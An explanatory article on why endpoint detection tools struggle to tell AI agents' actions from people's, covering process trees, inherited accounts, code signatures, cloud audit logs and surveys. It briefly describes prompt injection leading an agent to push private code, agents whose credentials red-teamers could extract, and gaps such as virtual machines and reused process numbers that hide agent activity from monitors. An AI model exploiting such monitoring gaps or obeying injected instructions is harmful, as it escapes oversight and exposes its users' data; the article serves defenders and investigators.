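# Why endpoint detection tools struggle to tell AI agents' actions from people's

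## What does endpoint detection record, and what does it look for?

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software that records what happens on an organisation's computers, raises alerts on suspicious activity and can block it. An endpoint is any computer on which people or agents work, such as a laptop, workstation or server. Older antivirus software mostly inspected files before they ran. EDR keeps recording afterwards, because many intruders get in with stolen passwords, or use programs the organisation already trusts, and leave no obviously malicious file to find. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), a memorandum to US government agencies, described EDR as continuous monitoring of endpoints combined with rules-based analysis and response. It listed attribution as one of the purposes, along with visibility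 and response.

AI agents have made it harder to tell who performed an action on a computer. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Agents now run commands, edit files and operate browsers on ordinary work machines, usually under the account of whoever started them. Because EDR products tie activity to accounts, an investigator may find a command under an employee's name and have no ready way to tell from this alone whether the employee typed it.

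### What the sensor collects

An EDR product consists of a small program on every endpoint, called the sensor, and a central service that stores and analyses what the sensors send. (Vendors often call the sensor an "agent", a usage unrelated to AI.) The stream of event records from sensor to service is called telemetry. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the US government programme that writes requirements for commercial security products, sets minimum contents for it in *PP-Module for Endpoint Detection And Response (EDR)* (2026). The module requires an EDR system to collect account logins, the creation of processes (running instances of programs), the code libraries that processes load, the names of the files they create, and a few facts about the operating system. It does not require data on network connections, though commercial products do collect it.

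Sysmon, short for System Monitor, gives a more detailed public picture of what EDR sensors record. It is a free Microsoft tool that logs much of the same activity but does not analyze it. *Native Sysmon functionality coming to Windows* (Russinovich, 2025) announced that Microsoft would build it into the operating system in 2026, and Microsoft has since done so. *Sysmon v15.15* (Russinovich and Garnier, 2024) lists about thirty types of event. Some mark the start and end of processes. Others record the creation, overwriting and deletion of files, and changes to a file's creation date. Intruders sometimes alter that date so that a planted program appears to have come with the operating system. Network events cover connections, with addresses and ports, and look-ups of internet names. Each connection event includes the identifier of the process that made the connection, but Sysmon logs connections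 only if an administrator turns this on.

Two kinds of recorded events involve passwords and other credentials. The first is a login. The second is one process opening another, which Sysmon can log, when the opened process holds credentials. Russinovich and Garnier point to the Local Security Authority, the part of Windows that holds logged-in users' credentials in memory. Hacking tools read that memory to reuse the credentials on other machines.

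Endpoint detection records only part of what happens on a machine. Microsoft warns that Defender for Endpoint, its EDR product, is not meant to log every operation, and that the sensor throttles identical events when they repeat at a high rate. The service keeps the data for six months. EDR sensors don't record the screen, and they don't normally record keystrokes.

### One process event

Most detection work begins with the record of a process starting. Donohue reports in *Better know a data source* that about 97 per cent of the Windows detection analytics at Red Canary, a security company, have a process component, since every other action on a computer belongs to some process. The table below lists the main fields of such a record in Defender, taken from Microsoft's *DeviceProcessEvents* and a newer edition of the same list.

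| What the field holds | Name in Defender | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Time | ProcessCreationTime | When the new process started |
| Host | DeviceName | The computer's full network name |
| User identity | AccountName, AccountSid | The account under which the process runs; the SID (security identifier) is the account's number in Windows |
| Logon session | LogonId | Ties together processes from one login; unique only until the machine restarts |
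| Program path | FolderPath, FileName | Where the program file sits on disk |
| Hash | SHA1, SHA256 | A fingerprint computed from the file's contents |
| Signer | InitiatingProcessSignerType, InitiatingProcessSignatureStatus | Covers the parent's program file, not the new one |
| Command line | ProcessCommandLine | The full text of the command that started the program |
| Parent process | InitiatingProcessFileName, InitiatingProcessId | The process that started this one |
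| Grandparent | InitiatingProcessParentFileName | The process that started the parent |

The signer row is incomplete. A code signature is a cryptographic mark that shows who published a program and that nobody has altered it since. The signature fields in this table describe the initiating process, so a new program's signer appears only if that program later starts another process. For the new process itself, the table gives only the company name from the file's version information, which is plain text that any author can write.

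Donohue prints a complete record from a test. At 17:55:38 on 9 September 2022, cmd.exe, the Windows command prompt, started rundll32.exe from the Windows system folder. The version information lists Microsoft as the maker of rundll32.exe. These details are routine, but the command line is odd because it passes rundll32 a fragment of script that makes it open the calculator, which nobody needs rundll32 to do. The record also gives an account, a logon session and four hashes, but it has no field for whether a person typed the command or another program supplied it.

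An analyst can use the parent fields to link one machine's records into a process tree, also called process lineage, which shows which program started which. Windows reuses process numbers after a process ends, so Sysmon and Defender each add an identifier that stays unique. A new process ordinarily inherits its parent's account and logon session, so a whole branch of the tree is usually recorded under one user's name.

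### From events to alerts

Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* describes the events as "observational, not interpretive" and adds that no single one of them indicates malicious activity. Interpretation comes from detection logic, which draws on the reputation of files, on the identity of users and on behaviour. An old and common attack shows all of these at work. Suppose that an employee opens an invoice that came by e-mail, and a macro hidden in the document starts a shell (a program that carries out typed commands), which downloads another program and runs it. The process tree looks like this:

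```
explorer.exe              the Windows desktop
└─ winword.exe            Word, with the invoice open
   └─ powershell.exe      a shell, window hidden, told to download a file
      └─ update.exe       the downloaded program
```

File evidence is the quickest to check. The EDR service compares each file's hash with lists of known malware, checks its code signature, and looks up its reputation, roughly how many machines have run it and for how long. Donohue explains that these checks are hard to evade completely, because renaming PowerShell doesn't change its hash or original internal name, and altering the file enough to change those creates a program that no machine has run before. In the invoice case, Word and PowerShell are genuine Microsoft programs with good reputations. PowerShell is a living-off-the-land tool, a legitimate program that comes with the operating system and that intruders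 also use. Only update.exe could fail the checks, and it is already on the disk by then.

User identity helps even less here, because the whole process tree runs under the employee's account, on the employee's laptop, in the session the employee started that morning. Identity evidence helps in other cases, such as when an account logs in from an unfamiliar address, moves from machine to machine, or acquires administrator rights it lacked an hour before. NIAP gives the last two, lateral movement and privilege escalation, as examples of what an EDR system should raise alerts on.

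What gives the attack away is the behaviour. Word has little reason to start a shell. LogRhythm's *Parent Process Name [7.2]*, a reference page for a log-analysis product, gives exactly this as the use of the parent field: to identify Office as the source of a malicious PowerShell process. A behavioural rule is a detection rule that fires on what a program does, whatever file it came from, and one for this case might have three conditions:

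- the parent is Word, Excel or PowerPoint;
- the child is a command shell;
- within a minute the shell, or a process below it in the tree, connects to an outside address and writes a program file.

The other evidence then adjusts the result. An unsigned file with an unknown hash raises the alert's severity, and so does an account with administrator rights. A match on an internal tool the company has approved may suppress the alert. An alert that isn't suppressed goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that reads alerts and investigates incidents. NIAP requires that an analyst there be able to end the process remotely and quarantine the endpoint or the file.

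Vendors usually label such an alert with terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' behaviour maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Its tactics are the goals an intruder has at successive stages of an attack, including initial access, execution, persistence (surviving a restart), credential access, lateral movement and exfiltration (getting data out). Under each tactic, the catalogue lists techniques, which are ways of reaching that goal. In the invoice case, the e-mail attachment falls under initial access, the hidden PowerShell command under execution, and the download under command and control, which covers an intruder's communication with a machine from outside. The sensor does not record purpose, so the tactic named in an alert reflects the rule writer's advance judgement that a certain pattern of events probably serves that goal.

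Expert rules miss attacks that no expert foresaw, so some systems learn what is normal and flag departures from it. Much of this research uses provenance graphs, which extend the process tree to include the files and network connections that each process touches. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that assumes things with the same identity should behave alike over time. Identity here means a program's name, a file's path or a network port, not a user account. In the paper's example, cat, a Linux command for displaying files, mostly reads files, while nginx, a web server, mostly handles network traffic, so a cat process that behaved like nginx would be suspect.

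Learned baselines can produce false alarms when legitimate work changes. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five systems that rely on such baselines, using data from the users of two commercial security services. Where harmless activity changed often, three of the five had false-positive rates above 23 per cent with no attack under way. On one real machine, about a fifth of the processes produced only log entries of kinds absent from the baseline. In the older research data on which developers usually test these systems, over 96 per cent of processes had fewer than 20 per cent unfamiliar entries. The five systems are research prototypes run on their default settings, so these are not the error rates of commercial EDR, but any method that treats unfamiliar activity as suspicious faces the same difficulty.

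### The assumption about accounts

Endpoint detection relies on the assumption that activity under an account is either its owner's or an intruder's, which seems so natural that product manuals rarely state it. NIAP defines the job of EDR as finding "potentially unauthorized activity", which presupposes someone with the authority to decide what is allowed. An investigation guide from Trellix, an EDR vendor, tells analysts to read the user and hostname fields as "Who executed the process and on which machine." But the user field records the account under which the process ran, not the person. Treating the two as the same was a reasonable shortcut when nearly all legitimate users of accounts were people or programs doing fixed jobs for them.

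The assumption was never quite true, because software updaters, scheduled jobs and scripts have run under people's accounts for decades. But these do the same few things each time, so an analyst can learn to recognise them or write an exception for them. An agent decides what to do as it works, and its next task may involve commands that nobody has run on that machine before.

CrowdStrike (2026), another EDR vendor, claimed in a product announcement that agents' behaviour on endpoints is "indistinguishable from legitimate user activity". The company was selling a product to address the problem. It said its sensors had detected more than 1,800 different AI applications on customers' devices, in nearly 160 million instances, but these figures cover all AI applications, not only agents. The same announcement says that security teams can trace suspicious activity back to the process it came from.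 If they can, "indistinguishable" may be fair for many single events but is too strong for the whole record.

### Three kinds of agent

How much an agent leaves in the telemetry depends a good deal on how it acts on the machine.

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor's agent work mainly through shell commands and files. The agent program sends the user's request to a language model, usually in a remote data centre, and the model returns a proposed action, such as a command to run. The program carries out the action and sends the output back to the model, which returns the next proposal. This loop may repeat dozens of times for one request. On the endpoint, it produces ordinary process, file and network events, such as a shell starting, the shell launching a compiler or package installer, and files changing. The agent program is often, but not always, an ancestor of these processes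 in the process tree.

A computer-use agent operates ordinary applications through the screen, mouse and keyboard. It takes a screenshot, the model chooses where to click or what to type, and the agent program passes that input to the operating system. If the agent saves a spreadsheet in Excel, Excel writes the file, and the file event lists Excel as the responsible process. This is an AI-mediated action, meaning that an ordinary application carries it out while an agent is operating that application.

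Browser agents do much the same inside a web browser. They can be built into the browser, added as an extension, or run as a separate program that controls the browser through an automation interface. They read pages, fill in forms and press buttons, often on sites where the user has already logged in. Endpoint telemetry records most of this activity only as network traffic from the browser, which produces a lot of traffic even without an agent.

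Many agents also act through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface for calling outside tools and data sources. The program that provides the tools, called an MCP server, may run on the endpoint as another process or on a remote machine. If it runs remotely, the endpoint's sensor cannot record the action itself.

Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material an agent reads, such as a web page, an e-mail or a code comment, so that the agent follows it as an instruction. The agent then carries out the attacker's instructions while still using the account, files and open sessions of the person who started it.

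An agent following injected instructions fits neither half of the old assumption, because the account's owner did not ask for the action and no intruder has logged in or necessarily installed anything. Investigators could once settle the matter by establishing who was using the account. Now they must find out whether an agent acted, whether a person asked for the action, and whether the action was harmful. Any combination of answers is possible. For example, an agent may delete the wrong folder during a task its user did set, or an employee may tell an agent to copy out the customer database.

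## Why do the user name and the code signature fail to show who acted?

Developers use a program called Git to keep successive versions of their code. The command git push sends new versions from a laptop to a shared server, often at GitHub, a company that hosts code. Suppose a developer called Dana corrects a mistake, opens a PowerShell window and types the command. An hour later she asks a coding agent on the same laptop to fix a failing test and push the result, and the agent runs the same command. The table compares the two pushes, using invented values, for a Windows laptop on which the agent runs directly under Dana's account.

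| Field | Typed by Dana | Run by the agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| User identity | CORP\dana, with her SID | CORP\dana, with her SID | Same |
| Logon session | Her 08:55 login | Her 08:55 login | Same |
| Program | git.exe, in Git's own folder | git.exe, in Git's own folder | Same |
| Hash | Fingerprint of that file | Fingerprint of that file | Same |
| Signer of git.exe | Publisher of that copy of Git | Publisher of that copy of Git | Same |
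| Command line | git push origin main | git push origin main | Often the same |
| Credential used | Dana's saved GitHub token | Dana's saved GitHub token | Same |
| Network address | The laptop's | The laptop's | Same |
| Parent process | PowerShell, which Dana opened | A shell that the agent started | May differ |
| Timing | Four minutes after her last command | Two seconds after the agent's last command | May differ |

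Only the parent process and the timing distinguish the two pushes, and neither is reliable. Dana and the agent may use the same shell program, in which case the difference lies further up the process tree. A script Dana wrote can also issue commands two seconds apart. Agents often string several commands together, but the command lines can still match because the shell starts a new process for each git command, and each process's event records only its own part of the line.

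The author's name on the code doesn't show whether Dana or the agent wrote it either. Git copies that name from a settings file, so the agent's changes normally carry Dana's name too. Some agents add a line listing themselves as co-author, but this is ordinary text that a user can switch off, delete or type by hand.

### What an agent inherits

When Dana logs in, Windows creates a security record with her account's SID, the groups she belongs to and the privileges she has. Each new process gets a copy from the process that started it, so if she opens the agent from her desktop, the agent, its shell and git all have the same record. Whenever one of them tries to open a file, Windows compares the record with the list of accounts that may open that file. The result is the same whether Dana or a language model chose the file, because the record doesn't include who chose it. macOS and Linux store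 the information differently, but the effect is much the same.

Git must also send GitHub proof that Dana may change the code. She signed in once, perhaps with a second check on her phone, and GitHub issued a token, a long secret string that stands in for a password. A program called a credential helper saved it on the laptop. At each later push, git gets the token from the helper and sends it to GitHub, which checks that the token is valid and that Dana's account has write access. The agent's push passes both checks, and the agent doesn't need to read the token because git fetches it. The push also comes from the laptop's usual network address, so a rule that flags activity from unfamiliar places does not flag it.

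Some organisations issue hardware keys that need a touch for every use, which would stop an agent from pushing code while Dana is at lunch. But a touch proves only that someone was beside the laptop. Dana may touch the key to approve a push she has not read.

Agents that do office work inherit much the same things. *The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About* (2026), an article by the security consultancy SRA, describes them as running under the user's SID, in the user's session and often through the user's regular applications. An agent in a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) may inherit less, because its processes can run under another account and lack the saved token until someone supplies it. But that separation can be incomplete. Claude Cowork, the Anthropic product in SRA's case study, runs in a virtual machine on the user's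 computer but can still work with files and applications outside it.

*Back to the Future*, a 2026 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that an agent with a local user's account can impersonate that user. It says this undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that whoever carried out an action cannot later plausibly deny it. The article treats this as an old problem. Security staff have always told people not to share passwords, and people now share them with agents.

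### What a signature covers

To sign a program, its publisher computes a hash of the file and signs the hash with a secret key. A certificate ties that key to the publisher's name. Windows can then recompute the hash and check it against the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the file. But the signature does not cover input the program receives while running, such as typed commands, documents or replies from the network.

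A code signature leaves out most of what determines a coding agent's behaviour. The signed file only runs the commands that the model generates, and those depend on the user's request and whatever the agent has read so far. The same file, with the same valid signature, can push a bug fix at Dana's request or push private code because of a prompt injection.

The signature on the shell is even less useful. Microsoft's signature on PowerShell is equally valid whether a command comes from Dana, an agent or a macro in a malicious invoice. If both shells were PowerShell, Defender's signature fields, which describe the parent's file, would show Microsoft as the signer for both pushes. Even the agent's own process may not have a signature that identifies the agent, because some agents are scripts that run inside a general-purpose program such as Node.js, which is signed by its own publisher.

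When the agent has its own signed program, the signature helps an analyst rule out malware that has borrowed the agent's name. The signature is good evidence that a particular company's agent was on the machine, but it doesn't show that the agent made the push or who instructed it. An organisation that suppresses alerts about programs from trusted publishers is also trusting whatever instructions those programs receive.

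### What reaches the cloud service

On the laptop, an investigator can check the parent process and the timing of nearby commands. GitHub receives much less. GitHub's *Audit log events for your enterprise* lists the fields of an ordinary log entry, including the acting account, a hashed token and a description of the client software. Dana's two pushes would show the same account and token, and the client software would be git both times, no matter what had started git.

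The list also includes a field for whether the actor was an agent. According to GitHub's *Agentic audit log events*, this field is always true for agent events, which also include the name of the person who initiated them and the identifier of the agent session, if there was one. GitHub provides a similar trail for code written by its own Copilot coding agent. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced that each of that agent's commits (saved changes) would contain a link to the log of the session that produced it. GitHub can do this because it knows when its own agent is at work. Dana's local agent, however, sends Dana's token through an ordinary copy of git, so a co-author line, if there is one, is the only thing in the push that could show GitHub an agent was involved.

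The difficulty grows with the number of services. An agent may read a ticket in one system, query a database in another and send an e-mail through a third, all with Dana's access. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi firm explores security concerns as AI agents act* (2026) points out that the logs may then show only that these actions were performed with the employee's credentials, not which of them she requested and which the agent chose. SC Media's opinion column *Your AI agent can't be authenticated by a password reset email* argues that agents that log in to websites through pages built for people leave entries indistinguishable from human sessions.

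An investigator can recover some of the missing information by matching the service's log to the laptop's telemetry. If GitHub recorded a push at 11:51:30 and git.exe started on Dana's laptop a second earlier, the two entries probably belong together, and the laptop's record then shows which process launched git.exe. Matching is harder for activity in a browser, which may have dozens of connections open. It fails when a remote MCP server uses Dana's token from a data centre, because the laptop has no corresponding event.

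Sometimes the account's owner wasn't involved at all. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, found several agents that held individual users' credentials but were open to any authorised user on the internal network. A colleague could give such an agent a task, and the log of the service it used would show the name of the credentials' owner, who had neither acted nor asked the agent to act. In many cases the team could also extract the credentials and use them elsewhere.

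Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* calls it "impossible" to tell what acted, for whom and with what authority when agents use shared or borrowed credentials. That is fair for a log that contains only the credential, but too strong for a push from a monitored laptop.

### The person, the agent, or the person through the agent

SRA reduces the investigator's problem to whether the human acted, the AI acted, or the human told the AI to act. Suppose one of the pushes under Dana's name sent her employer's private code to a public site. Insider-threat staff, who look for employees misusing their access, would want to know which of the three had happened, as would the company's lawyers and auditors.

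If Dana typed the command herself, the inquiry is familiar. Insider-threat staff look for a motive and for other signs, such as files copied to a personal drive in the same week. The lawyers ask whether she knew the site was public. The log entry correctly shows an employee using her own access, so an auditor, who checks whether the company's controls worked, only has to determine whether the rules allowed it.

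If the agent pushed the code without anyone asking, searching for Dana's motive wastes time and may lead to an unfair accusation. The useful evidence is what the agent had been reading and what its settings allowed. If that evidence reveals a prompt injection, the company is dealing with an outside attacker, even though no one stole a password. An auditor could not treat the log as proof that Dana approved the action, because the account name in it is accurate but shows only which account was used.

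If Dana told the agent to do it, her wording matters a great deal in judging her intent. If she wrote "Push this to the public site", the agent was her tool, and a saved copy of the request may be better evidence of intent than a typed command would have been. If she wrote "Publish the demo" and the agent chose the wrong folder, that is closer to carelessness. Many agents also ask for permission before certain steps, so Dana may have clicked to approve the push. NIST cautions that people who face too many such requests learn to approve them by reflex, so a click shows that she allowed the push but is much weaker evidence that she understood it.

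A guilty employee can also blame the AI. SRA expects people to use this excuse when someone deletes a database, sends an unprofessional e-mail or visits an inappropriate website. The account name does not show whether the employee or the AI acted, so it cannot be used to disprove a false claim or clear an employee who is telling the truth.

Finding that an agent made the push could end the case against Dana but leave her employer liable. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, calls blaming the agent a shaky defence for businesses under existing law. It describes a bill, announced by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy on 1 October 2026, that could make both the builders of agents and the businesses running them liable, in civil and criminal law, when agents hack something. The firm adds that one large AI provider's updated terms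 make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

### What organisations say about themselves

Most evidence on how many organisations have this problem comes from surveys. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reported that 68 per cent of organisations could not "very clearly distinguish" between AI agents' actions and people's. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association, conducted the survey online in January 2026 and received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells identity and access management for AI agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

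The 68 per cent includes anyone who can tell agents from people, but not "very" clearly. The report's summary and the Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), both omit "very", which makes the result sound worse than it does in the body of the report.

In the same survey, 69 per cent agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or to whoever initiated them, though only 25 per cent agreed strongly. If both questions went to everyone, at least 37 per cent of respondents must have given both answers. The answers are compatible, because a company may be able to find out who started a known agent session but be unable to tell whether an agent was behind an unexplained entry under Dana's name, the kind of entry investigators usually start from.

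The survey also covers far more than endpoints, so the 68 per cent is not a failure rate for EDR. Only 34 per cent of respondents said that their agents interacted with endpoints or devices. Respondents could report several ways of representing an agent's identity. While 31 per cent said that agents operated under a human user's identity, as Dana's does, 43 per cent mentioned shared service accounts, where the log may not contain a person's name at all.

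An earlier survey gave a much lower figure for tracing. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) collected 285 responses in September and October 2025 for Strata Identity, another vendor of identity software, and found that 28 per cent could reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system across all environments. The two surveys had different samples, and tracing actions "reliably" and "across all environments" is a much stricter standard than agreeing that one can trace an agent's actions. In the same survey, 84 per cent doubted that they would pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access controls.

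These figures all reflect what professionals believe about their own organisations. They are reasonable evidence that many security staff lack confidence in their logs and that agents often work under borrowed accounts, but they do not measure how often an investigator would misidentify who acted. Measuring that would require giving investigators events of known origin and counting their correct answers, which none of these surveys did.

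Confidence can also be misplaced. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) carried out a third survey, for Token Security, which received 418 responses. In it, 68 per cent of respondents were highly confident in their visibility into AI agents, while 82 per cent had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, so at least half of the respondents were in both groups. Some of them may have been confident because they had found the agents, but they had not known about them until then.

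## When does the process tree reveal an agent, and where does it stop?

Dana's two pushes differed in only two fields, one of which was the parent process. In a March 2026 interview with the news site VentureBeat, Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, described using that field to tell an agent from a person. In most default logs, a browser session looks the same whether an agent or the user is running it. But Zaitsev said he could "walk up that process tree" and see whether the user had launched Chrome from the desktop or an application such as Claude Cowork or ChatGPT had launched it. If one of those applications had launched it, he concluded, an agent controlled the browser. CrowdStrike sells software that records process trees, so he has an interest in this answer, but anyone with the same records can check it.

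### Walking up from the browser

Suppose an analyst wants to know who was behind a connection from Dana's laptop to a payroll website. The process tree might have either of these forms, where agent.exe stands for any agent application:

```
Dana opened the browser        The agent opened the browser

explorer.exe                   explorer.exe
└─ chrome.exe                  └─ agent.exe
   └─ chrome.exe                  └─ chrome.exe
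                                     └─ chrome.exe
```

The analyst starts with the process identifier in the network event. Chrome divides its work among several processes, so the identifier usually belongs to a helper and not the main browser. The record of the helper's start contains its parent's identifier, which the analyst uses to look up the main Chrome process. The parent of that process is the Windows desktop in the first tree and the agent in the second.

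Dana started the agent from her desktop too, so both trees end at explorer.exe, and the analyst can't tell them apart by the top process alone. The analyst has to look for an agent on the way up. Some scoring methods give an agent more weight the closer it is to the event.

Recognising the agent takes some prior knowledge. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes an open-source Windows detector that comes with a list of 39 AI tools and identifies them by details such as file names, install paths and publishers. On the test workstation, Claude Code appeared under its own name with two command shells below it, which is the easiest case for an analyst. A home-made agent may be a short Python script, and then the tree contains only python.exe, the same program that runs every other Python script on the machine.

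Even a complete walk of the process tree supports a narrower conclusion than Zaitsev's, because it shows which program started the browser, not who used it afterwards. If Dana clicks a link in the agent's chat window while Chrome is closed, Chrome may start as a child of the agent application even though no agent is operating it. She may also take over a window the agent opened, perhaps to enter a password. The case for an agent is stronger if the browser's command line contains the switches that programs use to automate it. Canale and Soulis's detector also looks for these switches.

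### Programs that were already running

A process keeps the parent it had when it started, whoever uses it later. Suppose Dana opens a spreadsheet in the morning and later asks a computer-use agent to correct some figures in it:

```
explorer.exe
├─ excel.exe      Dana opened it at 09:05; it saves forecast.xlsx at 11:40
└─ agent.exe      sends Excel the clicks and keystrokes
```

When an agent saves a file by clicking in Excel, the sensor records both processes, but the file event identifies only Excel as the source. Without a record of the clicks, an analyst can tell only that the agent was running at the time. Windows flags simulated input to programs that monitor the mouse and keyboard, but the flag doesn't identify the sender, and remote-support and accessibility tools also simulate input. A timestamped log of the agent's clicks, kept by the agent itself, would be more useful.

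The same difficulty arises in Zaitsev's browser example if Louis has already opened Chrome. When an agent application asks for a page, Windows starts a second chrome.exe, which passes the address to the running browser and exits. The sensor can record this brief process, with the agent as its parent and the address on its command line, but the traffic that follows comes from the browser Louis opened. If the agent then controls that browser through a local network port, a record of the connection would link the agent to the browser. An agent that works as a browser extension may not need such a connection, and then only the browser or the agent can supply the missing record.

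Editors cause a subtler problem. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, has a built-in terminal, and some agents that run as extensions of the editor send their commands there:

```
Code.exe                     the editor
├─ Code.exe                  helper that runs terminals
│  └─ powershell.exe
│     ├─ git.exe             Dana typed this command
│     └─ git.exe             the agent sent this one
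└─ Code.exe                  helper that runs extensions, including the agent
```

Here the sensor fully records both git processes, but their ancestors are identical. If the extension opens its own terminal, its commands fall under a separate shell, so the analyst can group them but can't tell whose they are. Other extensions start a shell directly, which then appears under the extension helper or a separate agent program. For example, Canale and Soulis found GitHub Copilot running as its own process within VS Code. That process shows that Copilot was active, but to attribute a command using the tree, an analyst would have to know how that version of Copilot runs commands. With a list of the commands the extension sent, the analyst could tell them apart from the person's.

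The overall shape of the tree doesn't help either. Canale and Soulis tried a simple rule that flagged any process with an outbound encrypted connection and a shell below it. On their workstation, the rule flagged Claude Code, but also VS Code and the Windows desktop, both of which start shells and keep connections open.

Some helper programs stay running so that the next request is faster. Gradle, a common tool for building Java programs, works this way:

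```
09:10   Dana's PowerShell → build server, which stays running
11:30   agent → shell → build client, which sends the server a request
11:30   build server → test program, which deletes a folder
```

An analyst who starts from the deleted folder and traces the process tree upward will reach the build server and then Dana's PowerShell. Each link is correct, but the chain leads to the wrong requester. The opposite error can occur if the agent started the server, because Dana's later builds then appear under the agent. The sensor does record the build client under the agent, which is a useful clue, but it doesn't record the client's request to the server. The server's log might contain that request. If not, the analyst can look for a local connection between the client and the server at 11:30, provided the sensor records local connections.

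### Schedulers, services and virtual machines

Agents often set up work for later, and people ask them to. Suppose the agent creates a scheduled task that prepares a report overnight:

```
16:00   agent → PowerShell → creates the task "Nightly report"
02:00   Task Scheduler service → PowerShell → report script
```

The sensor can record both events, but the second tree leads to a Windows service, because the service started the script. Neither Dana nor the agent appears in that tree. To link the two events, the analyst needs the task's name from the record of what ran at 02:00 and an earlier record of who created or last changed a task with that name. Windows can log both if an administrator has turned the logging on.

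System services can also start programs under a person's account. Canale and Soulis's detector runs hourly as SYSTEM, a built-in Windows account with extensive rights. If it finds an unapproved agent, it displays a notice on the user's screen through a process that runs under that user's identity. The telemetry then shows a service starting a process as Dana, though she had no part in it. Some desktop agents come with their own SYSTEM service, so an action they start this way could also appear under Dana's name with a service as its parent. An investigator would need the service's log of requests to establish what prompted the action.

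The logon session can narrow the search. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, calls the logon identifier the key to correlating Windows events, because the same number appears in records of sign-ins, process starts and file access. A scheduled task may run in a new session, in which case the analyst can tell that the script didn't come directly from the session Dana was using. The identifier can't distinguish the agent's actions from Dana's within the session they share.

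A virtual machine can hide the whole tree. Version 2 of the Windows Subsystem for Linux, WSL 2, runs Linux in a virtual machine on a Windows computer, and many developers work inside it:

```
On Windows:      explorer.exe → terminal → wsl.exe
Inside Linux:    agent → bash → git
```

Canale and Soulis ran a test agent inside WSL 2, and their detector missed it, as did the three simpler detectors they compared it with. All four read the Windows tables of processes and connections, which do not list what runs inside WSL 2's virtual machine. This was one test case without a commercial EDR product, but any sensor that watches only Windows processes has the same limit. It may record that wsl.exe started, and perhaps changes to files that Linux shares with Windows, but those changes would appear to come from a Windows process that serves the files.

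A second sensor inside the virtual machine could record the missing branch. The analyst would still need to match that branch to the Windows program that started the session, by time or by an identifier that both sensors record. The same applies to the part of Claude Cowork that runs in a virtual machine, even though Zaitsev used Cowork as an example of an ancestor he could find. The Windows tree includes a browser that Cowork launches on Windows, but not commands run inside the virtual machine.

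### Parents that the log cannot identify

Sometimes the tree was informative but the log keeps too little of it. Windows can record process starts without any EDR product, as event 4688. According to EventSentry's *Event ID 4688*, a reference page from a maker of monitoring software, the event contains the number of the process that started the new one and, since Windows 10, that process's program name. It has no field for the grandparent:

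```
What happened:      agent.exe → powershell.exe → git.exe
What git's event    
contains:                       powershell.exe → git.exe
```

If PowerShell's own event is still in the log, the analyst can look up its parent and reach the agent. But an agent or a shell may have been open for days, and the log may have overwritten the older event by then. The analyst then can't trace the process tree past PowerShell, which any program could have started. Defender's record includes the grandparent, so it would still contain agent.exe in this example, but not if there were one more shell in between.

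Because Windows reuses process numbers, the parent number in a record can also lead the analyst to the wrong process, as Microsoft's *Process_V2_TypeGroup1 class*, a reference page, warns. With invented numbers, it could happen like this:

```
10:00   agent, number 4312, starts a shell, number 5120
10:01   the agent exits, and Windows frees number 4312
10:05   Dana opens her mail program, which receives number 4312
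10:10   the shell is still running, with parent number 4312
```

A tool that looks up number 4312 at 10:10 will report that the mail program started the shell. That would hide the agent and make an innocent command resemble the start of an e-mail attack. Microsoft's *Why is CreateToolhelp32Snapshot returning incorrect parent process IDs all of a sudden?* (2015) describes a similar case. A customer tried to list the programs that its application had started, and the list included two core Windows processes, wininit.exe and csrss.exe. Both had parent number 0x15C, which Windows had since reassigned to the customer's application.

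The same article suggests comparing start times. A parent process must start before its child, so if the mail program started at 10:05 and the shell at 10:00, the mail program can't be the shell's parent. This check exposes the error but doesn't identify the real parent, and the tool may lack permission to read the start time. The article instead recommends a job object, a Windows feature that groups processes so that a program can list them without relying on parent numbers. Like the kernel labels that some researchers have proposed for agents, a job object has to be in place before the activity starts.

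For past events, the unique identifiers that Sysmon and Defender add work better. The community guide *Process Events* explains that Sysmon repeats a process's identifier in every event about it. Sysmon also gives each logon session a lasting identifier. An organisation loses this advantage if it copies only the ordinary process number to the system where its analysts search.

Tools that inspect only the processes running at a given moment can also lose the link between an agent and a program it started if an intermediate process has exited. Canale and Soulis discovered this because they used a coding agent to run their tests. In one test, their detector attributed an MCP server that the test had started to that agent. This was correct, since the agent was the server's ancestor, but it spoiled the experiment. They then started each test through a small launcher that exited at once, and the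 detector no longer found a living ancestor. Ordinary programs use launchers as well. A sensor that recorded the launcher's start would keep the link after the launcher exited.

All of these breaks happen without anyone trying to deceive. An intruder can also falsify lineage, so if one may have been on the machine, even a complete tree needs support from other evidence.

### Missing records and unsearched records

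In May 2026 VentureBeat returned to Zaitsev's point and wrote that analysts cannot tell from most enterprise logging whether a person or an agent launched a browser session. Neither of its articles gives a count to support "most". The claim also covers two different failures, since the record may never have existed or may be somewhere the analyst hasn't looked.

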